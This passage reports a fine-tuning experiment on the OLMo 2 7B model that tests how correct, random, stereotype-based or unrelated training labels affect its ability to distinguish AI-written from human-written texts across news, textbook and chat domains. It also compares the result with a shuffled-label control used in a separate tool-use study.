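Laubrock assigned the training data directly. Every run started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model and used LoRA to train on the same 20,000 conversations from the model's original supervised data. Four of the five conditions added 1,994 judgments of German news texts. In three of these, the model labeled each text as human or AI. The training labels were correct in one condition, random in another, and based on the stereotype that AI writing is formal in the third. In the fourth, the model answered an unrelated yes-or-no question about each text's topic. Each condition had three seeds. The table gives the average d' for telling AI texts from human ones.

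| Training condition | New texts like the training texts | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Short chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Official supervised model | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

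The random labels are the most useful control, because training on them teaches the model the question and the answer format without any valid rule. Correct labels raised d' relative to random labels by 2.23 on the local newspaper (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 3.17) and by 1.36 on the textbook summaries (1.11 to 1.64). On the newspaper, textbook and chat texts, training on the unrelated question left d' close to its level without added judgments, so practice at judging texts does not explain the gains.

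On the chats, training on the same correct labels lowered d' by 0.36 compared with training on random ones (interval −0.69 to −0.06). Laubrock suggests that the features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate the opposite in chat messages. To test this, he trained a simple classifier to recognize AI-written news from the base model's internal states and applied it to the 300 chats. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

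The intervals account for variation between texts but not between training runs. The gains on the newspaper and textbook texts are so large that this omission hardly matters, but the loss on the chats is less certain. Runs with random labels were also unstable, with criteria ranging from −1.10 to +2.33. The stereotype condition is harder to interpret because its labels were related to text length, topic and the model that wrote the text.

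Dong and colleagues used a similar control, training on shuffled labels, when they trained models to judge whether using a tool would be wise. Correct labels raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points on the researchers' own test, while shuffled labels lowered it. On outside benchmarks, however, shuffled labels changed d' and the criterion about as much as correct ones did. Without the control, the researchers could have attributed those changes to the content of the labels.

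Laubrock's experiment shows that a small set of labels can determine how a model responds to a class of texts. It doesn't explain why d' fell in the released OLMo 2, because training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the official model's decline on newspaper and textbook texts. Those conversations made up about 2% of the original data, and the official training adjusted all the weights. A search of the full data found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, so wrong authorship labels probably did not cause the decline. Laubrock suggests training on a larger share of the original conversations, or removing and adding particular kinds, such as those in which the assistant talks about AI.
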